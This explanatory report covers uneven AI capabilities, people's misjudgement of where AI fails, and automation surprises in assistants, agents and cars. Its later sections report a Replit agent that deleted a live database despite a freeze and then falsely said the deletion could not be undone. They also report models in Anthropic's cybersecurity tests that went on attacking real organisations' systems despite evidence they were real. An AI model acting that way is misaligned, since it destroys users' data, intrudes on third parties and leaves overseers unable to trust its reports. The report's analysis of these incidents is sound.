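They also examined how success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a person 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos completed half of those that take 16 hours, 240 times as long. Throughout that period, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of the length at which they succeeded half the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, this ratio would be about a third. For people it is 0.04, so their risk must fall a good deal as the work goes on. Mineault and colleagues think this is because people notice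 their mistakes and recover. Another possible reason is that the people who get far into a long task are more skilful. The models' success curve has stretched to longer tasks without changing shape, much like Gans's bridge when its maker adds pylons at random.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look at the training process instead. Training changes a model's internal numbers in many small steps, each meant to reduce a measure of its errors. Shu and Wei treat the total amount of change as a limited budget. Most of it goes to abilities that reduce the measured error a lot, and little goes to those that hardly affect it. For example, training that mainly rewards a model for predicting the next few words puts little pressure on it to keep a long plan consistent. Abilities do not always compete directly, because practice at one can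 also improve a related one.

This theory can be tested. It predicts that a larger model with the same narrow training goal will be better overall but still uneven, and that adding a goal for a neglected ability will revive it. Shu and Wei's paper is mainly theoretical, though, and it measures jaggedness by how much *gains* differ between abilities. That measure can move in the opposite direction from the index of Morris and colleagues. For example, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the mathematics score rose by 0.30 and the puzzle score by 1.49, and these very uneven gains made the model less jagged on that index.

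Models may also learn a necessary intermediate step only partly, or learn it and fail to use it. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, tested this with small networks and an invented game in which he could calculate every right answer. Each board has five slots holding weights, but only the first slot's total matters. A total of 24 or more makes the board high and switches a hidden mode on, 12 or less makes it low and switches the mode off, and anything between is neutral and leaves the mode unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next board, and the network has to predict those odds. To do this reliably, it must work out each board's category and keep track of the mode, though Tsiokos trained it only on the prediction.

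The networks were almost perfect on average, with a mean error of at most 0.0003 bits, against 0.0135 for a predictor that knew the current board but ignored all earlier ones. But when Tsiokos constructed particular sequences of boards, the networks' worst predictions were about as wrong as if they had mistaken which mode was on, a larger error than the predictor that ignored history ever made.

Many mistakes were near the boundaries between categories. In a later round of training, Tsiokos tested three networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them. At least 88% of each network's misclassified boards had a first-slot total within one of a cutoff, although such boards make up less than 4% of all boards. Yet when he fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of earlier networks, it recovered the first slot's total 97–98% of the time. The totals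 of the other slots, which the prediction did not need, had become harder to recover than before training.

Tsiokos then trained networks to output the totals as well, and compared versions that could and could not use this output for their predictions. Three networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards when they could not use it, and 117, 43 and 39 when they could. Both versions had the same training data, so gaps in the data cannot explain the difference. Further training could also destroy what a network had learned. After a single update aimed only at better predictions, networks that had added up all 1,555 test sequences correctly got 393, 5 and 518 of them right. This fits Shu and Wei's idea that abilities compete during training, but Tsiokos did not establish that competition was the cause.

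These networks had only about 40,000 adjustable numbers, and he trained three for each condition. Some still failed when he gave them the exact totals, and he could not identify why. Large language models may therefore fail for quite different reasons. The failures on the car-wash questions do look similar, though, because models often had the relevant fact but did not apply it.

Research on large models also suggests that the form of a problem affects how well they solve it. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote 39 algebra problems about balancing scales and presented each in words and in pictures. Over six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, performance on the written version rapidly approached mastery, so the models could evidently do the algebra, but performance on the picture version improved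 much more slowly. The researchers suspect that the models' design favours language, but acknowledge that too little visual training data might also be the reason.

The cause of the unevenness determines the remedy. More examples help if the training data has gaps, and a new training goal helps if the old one leaves out an ability. If a model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, the people who build products around it may be able to help without retraining it. The evidence for this last possibility has become much stronger in 2026.

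### Where leading models still fail

The best models now seem to have little trouble with simple written questions. They got near-perfect results on Kelly and colleagues' elementary prompts, though a low reasoning-effort setting can still cause many mistakes. Because earlier models had failed these prompts, the test can show that old gaps have closed, but it might miss new ones.

Lists of what AI cannot do can go out of date within months. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) named ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, as one of the more durable human advantages. People had succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, while leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winner of the annual competition had scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The competition entries are not everyday assistants,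 but their scores show that the puzzles are no longer beyond AI.

People can also work out a simple game without instructions, and until recently models were terrible at this. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this ability, ARC-AGI-3, which presents a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions without stating the rules or the goal. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which comes from people seeing the game for the first time. The best verified score by a leading model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

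The same model also scored 99.9%. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (Digital Matters, 2026) explains that the difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls things like what it sees and what it can carry over from one step to the next. The model scored 62.7% when ARC Prize used a standard harness that works with any company's models, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter from its maker, according to Faisal. So a person who uses a model through one product may run into a weakness that someone using the same model elsewhere never sees. Morris and colleagues' index covers only the model, but they had already suggested that measuring the whole system, including its tools and interface, may be more relevant in practice.

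Physical work remained a major weakness of AI systems in the most recent figures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. An assistant's ability to explain how to fold a fitted sheet therefore doesn't show that a robot can fold one.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues asked models to spot what was missing from an image, such as an essential part of an object, and found little progress over several generations. The newest models in their comparison were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and Google and OpenAI have each released a new generation since. Models had this weakness in early 2026, but it may have shrunk or disappeared by now.

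### Is the unevenness shrinking?

AI systems are improving quickly at the tasks they do worst, but whether they are becoming less uneven overall depends on how one counts scores on the tasks they do best. Suppose a model improves from 3 to 10 human standard deviations at mathematics, and from −1 to 1 at counting objects. An index of unevenness that caps scores at 3 would fall from 2 to 1, but without the cap it would rise from 2 to 4.5.

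Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they accept that it could be a temporary stage before systems can repair their own weaknesses. For users, the capped index better indicates how a model handles ordinary tasks, because it leaves out exceptional abilities that tasks such as counting mugs don't require. The uncapped index may better indicate how surprised users will be when the model miscounts, since people form their expectations partly from the most impressive things they have seen it do.

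## Why can people not tell in advance where an AI system will fail?

People cannot tell in advance where an AI system will fail mainly because they judge it as they would judge another person, a habit called human projection. The system's failures do not follow the human pattern closely enough for this to work reliably. People still rely on projection because they cannot test the system on everything and often know little else about it. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) measured how much this habit misleads them.

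### What one failure seems to prove

Suppose an agent, a person or a machine, is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong agents fail 2% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Weak agents fail 30% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. All these figures are invented. If the agent fails one task, how likely is it to be strong?

In a hypothetical group of 100 strong agents and 100 weak ones, 2 strong agents and 30 weak ones fail an easy task, so the chance that a given failure came from a strong agent is 2 in 32, or 6%. On a hard task, 30 strong agents and 80 weak ones fail, so the chance is 30 in 110, or 27%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

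Now suppose the agent is an AI system, and what people find hard makes no difference to it. Strong systems fail 10% of all tasks and weak ones fail 40%. Either failure then leaves the chance of "strong" at 10 in 50, or 20%. The same arithmetic works for successes:

| Task | Strong agents fail | Weak agents fail | Chance of "strong" after a failure | Chance of "strong" after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
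| Easy for people | 2% | 30% | 6% | 58% |
| Hard for people | 30% | 80% | 27% | 78% |
| Any task, if human difficulty is irrelevant | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Someone who projects therefore underrates the system after it fails an easy task (6% instead of 20%) and overrates it after it fails a hard one (27%). They also greatly overrate it after it succeeds at a hard task.

The mistake carries over to the next task. After the easy failure, a person who projects is nearly sure that the system is weak and expects it to succeed at a hard task only 23% of the time, when the right figure for this system is 66%. A programmer in that position would stop using an assistant that could still do most of the difficult work.

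Dreyfuss and Raux build projection from two assumptions. The first is that ability is a single scale, so that whoever is better at one task in a subject is at least as good at the others. Designers of school tests assume much the same about pupils. The second concerns how hard a person thinks a task is for the AI:

`perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI`

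The number λ measures the degree of projection. At 0, a person knows what is hard for the AI, and at 1 they judge entirely by what is hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) defines one version of difficulty for the AI as the model's expected success rate, the chance that it gets a question right on a given attempt. Users rarely see that number, so some projection may be a reasonable guess. Dreyfuss and Raux think that having so little information can be enough to cause it.

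### Predicting ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. Then they gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which is now too old for its scores to represent current systems. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

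The researchers asked 911 people to solve ten of the questions and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small payment for accuracy. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty.

People's estimates of ChatGPT's success rate fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate hardly changed. So they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Their estimates for a random person fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. But when Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who thought most highly of the random person, those estimates fell at almost the same rate as the ones for ChatGPT. People may therefore have judged what was hard for ChatGPT as they would for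 a very good student.

In a second part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on one of the hardest questions, saw how it had done on a different question, and then revised their estimate. As the theory predicts, a failure lowered the estimate more when the failed question was easy, and a success raised it more when the question was hard. Based on the regressions, the gap between the effects of easy and hard questions was about 13 percentage points after a success but only about 5 after a failure. Generalizing from an impressive answer was thus the stronger effect here, which doesn't fit the common view that silly mistakes do the most harm. The design may explain this, because the question people were predicting was itself hard, so success at another hard question was closer evidence than failure at an easy one.

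### Sixty chances to learn

Because one observation gives users little information, Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment to test whether people work out the true pattern after dozens. Participants made 60 decisions. Each time, they saw a mathematics problem, chose whether a random person or an AI would solve it, and found out whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems had blue borders and half had green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each.

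At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour. The success rates make it possible to work out what each choice was worth:

| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems, people for the easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems, people for the hard ones | 8.9 |

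In theory, someone who fully projects can never settle on the best option, which is to give the AI only the hard problems. They see it do much better than people on those problems and conclude that it has more ability. Because they assume a single scale of ability, they expect it to be better at the easy problems too and hand those over as well. They could keep using people for everything indefinitely, though, because if they never try the AI, they get no evidence that it would do better.

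The experiment presented the AI in two ways. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced its sample answers as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box", described with no reference to humans. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to reduce projection. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

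These percentages come from groups of only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier round, with groups of 150 and 159, fewer people also gave everything to the black box, but there was no increase in the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux believe that many of those participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second round. This is a plausible fix, but they made it after seeing the first results, and the improvement only just reached statistical significance. The finding that a human-like presentation leads more people to hand over everything is better supported. Part of this effect arose because the black box lowered expectations of the AI in general, but a significant difference remained after the researchers allowed for this.

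Chance probably accounts for some of the wrong choices too. A participant who gave 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI would have seen the AI do at least as well about three times in ten, even though people were better at them. Mistakenly giving the AI everything also lowered the score by only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, while refusing to use it lowered the score by 4.3.

### How a better model can do worse

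When people choose what to use a model for, its results depend on their expectations as well as its ability. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question.

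Someone who tries Model A soon sees that it can only do arithmetic, and uses it for that. Someone who sees Model B succeed at multivariable calculus assumes that it can do all of mathematics. With ten questions of each kind, the outcome would be:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 right | 10 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not asked | 10 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Not asked | 10 right |
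| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 67% |

Model B still gives its user twice as many right answers. It is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is likely for an engineer calculating roof loads, but not for a student who can check answers in the back of the book.

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge, from a model's answer to one question, how likely it is to get another right. To estimate this function, they collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. In each case, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then change the estimate.

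For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their beliefs. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, would barely change their belief about the model's arithmetic. The researchers focused on pairs likely to change people's beliefs and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted an average chance of change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures measure how often people revise their beliefs, not by how much. In one example, similar to the easy failure above, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would make people doubt that the model could handle complex chemistry, but a right answer would hardly affect their belief.

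Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their actual answers matched these estimated beliefs. For a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure of it, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the small model Alpaca came last with 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

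The evidence for this reversal is thin. At the strictest threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. The score is also an average over those questions, so having fewer of them barely improves GPT-4's result. The first- and last-ranked models differ by a percentage point or two of misplaced confidence. In addition, BERT estimated people's beliefs, and nobody in the study relied on any of the models. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these scores don't establish that GPT-4 did.

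### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either project with the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and the results could well differ. Since the best models now rarely fail on elementary questions, how hard people find a question may predict these models' failures better than it did ChatGPT 3.5's, and projection would then mislead people less. But people who have seen a model produce expert work probably expect even more of it on easy tasks than people did in 2023.

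Some more recent evidence suggests that people and machines still differ over what is difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether language models could judge how hard exam questions are for students. Larger models were not reliably better. The models' estimates tended to match one another but not the difficulty students had, partly because the models could not disregard their own knowledge. A model's rating of a question as easy is therefore a doubtful guide to how hard people will find it.

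People also expect AI to choose as humans do on questions that have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take with money, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose as they had. They showed this bias about equally when predicting other people's choices, but those predictions were much more accurate overall.

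He and colleagues show mathematically that this misperception can turn an improvement into a loss, much as in the calculus example. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an AI's choices are 4 units away from what a user wants, and that the harm is the square of the distance, or 16. The user thinks the distance is half as large and so expects a harm of only 4. Deciding alone would take time and effort equivalent to a harm of 3, so the user decides alone. Then the maker reduces the distance to 3. The real harm is now 9, but the user expects 2.25, so they delegate the decision and suffer a harm of 9 instead of 3. Further improvement would eventually make delegation worthwhile, so users are worse off only while the AI seems good enough to delegate to but isn't.

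### When practice helps

People can learn where a system fails if the failures form a simple pattern and they find out about each one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which an AI labelled objects on a factory line as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they pressed a button to get the right answer instead. The researchers had generated the defects at random, so players could not learn to spot them and could make money only by learning when the AI was wrong.

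For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles only. She then wrongly trusted Marvin on small blue circles several times before learning to override it on those too, and later made the same mistake on a red one. Eventually she realised that colour did not matter, and from about the 45th object she made almost no mistakes.

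Players generally improved with practice, but less so when the pattern had more parts, such as when Marvin failed on both red squares and small circles. They also did worse when the pattern held only some of the time, and when objects had more visible features that might matter. These results probably overstate people's ability somewhat, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying.

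It is much harder to learn when a language model will fail than when Marvin will. Questions differ in many ways, such as topic, length and wording, and the model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Users also can't learn from a wrong answer if they never find out it was wrong.

Even with immediate feedback, people learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with what appeared to be a single AI on three kinds of task. It was a script that was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten tasks of each kind and saw the correct answer every time. They changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given what they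 had said beforehand about how they would react. If an error should have lowered someone's estimate by 10 points, the estimate typically fell by about 5.

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one kind of task to the next. For every 10 points higher their belief in the AI was at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next, but participants didn't know that. With an unfamiliar system, it seems fair to treat good work on one task as slight evidence of quality elsewhere, though for a jagged system this inference can be quite wrong.

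Longer experience outside the laboratory does not clearly help either. He et al. found no evidence that people who had used generative AI more were better at predicting GPT-4o's choices. The people compared also differed in other ways, so the study can't rule out that practice helps some of them.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to do two short tasks, such as simple arithmetic, either with a chatbot or alone. Participants could then choose how to do two more. Those who had used the chatbot chose it again for 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to believe that it saved time. On the easy tasks, it made people about 10 seconds slower. The experiment studied speed, not errors, but users could have checked their speed with a watch. Errors are less obvious, so people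 are probably no better at noticing them.

Asking an AI system to explain itself may mainly make people more confident in their predictions of what it will do. In a small test reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

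### When the system changes

When the maker of an AI system updates it, what users have learned about it can become wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor whose AI system is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The maker then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, the doctor may make worse decisions about elderly patients because she has stopped checking its predictions for them.

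The researchers tested this in the factory game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 objects. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had previously got right. They earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn when Marvin failed.

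New errors of this kind are common unless makers try to prevent them. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using records about repeat offending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second version was always better overall, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training preserved more of those answers. The first improvements reduced accuracy only slightly, but keeping nearly all of the correct answers could reduce it a good deal.

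These were small programs that answered yes or no, so we should not expect the same percentages from a modern language model. But users face the same difficulty, and a new version can be just as misleading when it no longer has an old weakness. Gans points out that cautious users avoid tasks where they expect failure, so they may never discover that the latest model can do them.

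## What do such surprises look like in AI assistants, agents and cars?

Automation surprises in AI products can begin as they do in a cockpit, with a mode change that the user did not make. A model update has a date, and users can read about it, but some assistants also switch models mid-conversation. Agents and cars have limits that people may discover only when something goes wrong. The cockpit account explains some of these surprises much better than others.

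### GPT-5's automatic switcher

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, consisted of several models. A program called a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller "mini" version of each. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users assumed at launch that GPT-5 was a single model.

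OpenAI had disclosed this in its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which described the router and the mini versions. The post said that paid users could type something like "think hard about this" to make sure they got reasoning, but it also told people to just type their question and let GPT-5 handle the rest. Users could have known that a router existed, but they could not easily see which model had produced a particular answer.

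On GPT-5's launch day, the router that chooses which model answers each prompt broke for several hours. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Edge Singapore describes a test in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" instead of two. When the tester told it to "think harder", it got the answer right, apparently because the router had switched to the reasoning model. Someone who saw only the first answer might conclude that GPT-5 could not count letters. Some of what looks like jaggedness in one model may therefore be switching between a stronger model and a weaker one.

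After the launch, existing GPT-4o chats also opened in GPT-5, as Willison (2025) noted at the time, and the older models disappeared from consumer accounts without a notice period.

Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make reasoning easier to turn on manually. By 12 August, all paid users had GPT-4o back. In December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This made the mode easier to predict, but those users' hard questions no longer went to the stronger model automatically.

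It is hard to say how much of the backlash came from the hidden switching. Goldman reports that people also missed models they had treated as friends or therapists. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told her that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable model for general use, so customers had reason to expect that model's best answer. But because the company feared that people would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, it added classifiers (separate AI systems that check each request) and sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The post listed the kinds of requests that would be flagged: those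 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival one).

Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the launch post and described it only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safety. It applied to requests about developing leading language models. In the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

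In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the original text explicitly ruled out a switch. Without a switch, a label saying "Fable 5" would have been correct but would not have revealed the safeguard. A researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had reduced it.

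AI researchers protested, and the next day Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic now considered this the wrong trade-off. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour on 11 June:

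| Subject of a flagged request | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | The same |
| Developing leading language models | Fable 5 answers less well, without a notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |

The table applies to Anthropic's apps. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a switch to another model.

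The hidden safeguard affected so few requests that most of its critics had probably never received a weakened answer, and they could not have detected one if they had. The company's conduct surprised them at least as much as the model's behavior did.

Even the visible switches were easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. One testing company, Vals AI, gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions and let Opus 4.8 answer any that Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5% was an average over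 all sessions, and a biologist would have encountered the switch far more often.

By December 2026, users saw a notice at each switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Someone who asks about a toxin and then wants help with a household budget will get the weaker model for the budget too. Switching back may not last, because the toxin question is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user has never seen can cause a switch. Users can turn automatic switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

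### An agent that ignored a freeze

An AI agent can run commands as well as write answers, so a surprise may destroy something before the user has read any of the agent's output. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was using an agent from the software platform Replit to build an app for business contacts. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and expected nothing to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

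Despite its name, the freeze had not taken away the agent's ability to change the database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university blog, describes it as something Lemkin told the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) likewise reports that he had instructed it not to change code without permission. Such an instruction doesn't remove access, and Lemkin could not see that the agent still had it.

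When Lemkin questioned the agent, it reported that it had run unauthorised commands and that the deletion could not be undone. He seemed to believe this, according to The Stack, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data. The agent had therefore misled him twice, by acting during the freeze and by misreporting how bad the damage was.

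Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages to him. The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, since what the agent told him about recovery was false.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

Unlike the user in Lemkin's case, who was wrong about the agent, the operators in four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were wrong about the test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that the tests asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice computer. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had set up the environment incorrectly. In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

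The operators had a transcript of everything the models did, but single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Like the blank window in the MD-88, the transcripts contained the information but didn't alert anyone to it.

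The models also had evidence that their surroundings were real, and they responded to it differently. One checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake. But when researchers re-ran parts of that test, it usually continued. Another model correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A third, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that everything was simulated despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

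Anthropic at first treated the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mainly as operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. This would have been close to mode confusion, but in the machine rather than its user. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

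If a false belief caused the behaviour, as the first explanation holds, better information should have changed it. To test this, researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The operators' mistake was still necessary, because a model without internet access could not have reached anyone.

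In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because this test, unlike the original, was actually a simulation.

### Drivers and partial automation

Cars are the closest match to the cockpit. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, points out that drivers can believe the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. This happened in *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, where groups drove a Tesla Model X on real roads. When the experimenter asked one driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver was surprised to learn that it was off. A passenger asked whether Autopilot had steered through the winding stretch they had just driven, and the driver didn't think it had.

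Earlier Tesla studies had found the same confusion and offered different explanations. One was that Autopilot directs drivers' attention to the road, away from the controls that show its status, and another was that the car made no sound that was noticeable enough. Both can be true, because drivers who are watching the road, as they should, can hear a warning more easily than read a dashboard.

A driver can also know which mode is on but misjudge what it does. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night at over 70 miles per hour, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to take over. The data showed no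 braking or steering by the driver or the car before impact in either crash.

The NTSB concluded that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle stationary vehicles at that speed in the dark. Drivers can't learn this from a display that shows BlueCruise is on. The limit depends on speed. One driver was going 72 miles per hour in a 45 mph zone, and at 45 the system would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe.

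Ford had fitted a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, but a driver could be dangerously inattentive without triggering an alert. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, and the camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

The NTSB found over-reliance in the first crash, in San Antonio, where the car's touchscreen distracted the driver. In the second, in Philadelphia, over-reliance was probably one factor, along with substance use, speeding and phone use. Neither crash proves that the driver expected the car to brake. The NTSB recommended better driver monitoring, stronger federal standards, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers attentive.

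### How far the cockpit comparison goes

The cockpit account works best for products that switch between a few distinct states on their own. GPT-5's router met all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a surprise: it acted without a specific command, many users did not know about it, and it gave little sign of what it had done. Rushby's method would also suit this kind of switch. Users need a notice whenever the model answering is not the one they believe is answering.

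The hidden Fable 5 safeguard would have passed that check, because the user correctly believed that Fable 5 was answering. The designer would also have needed a variable for whether Anthropic had weakened the model.

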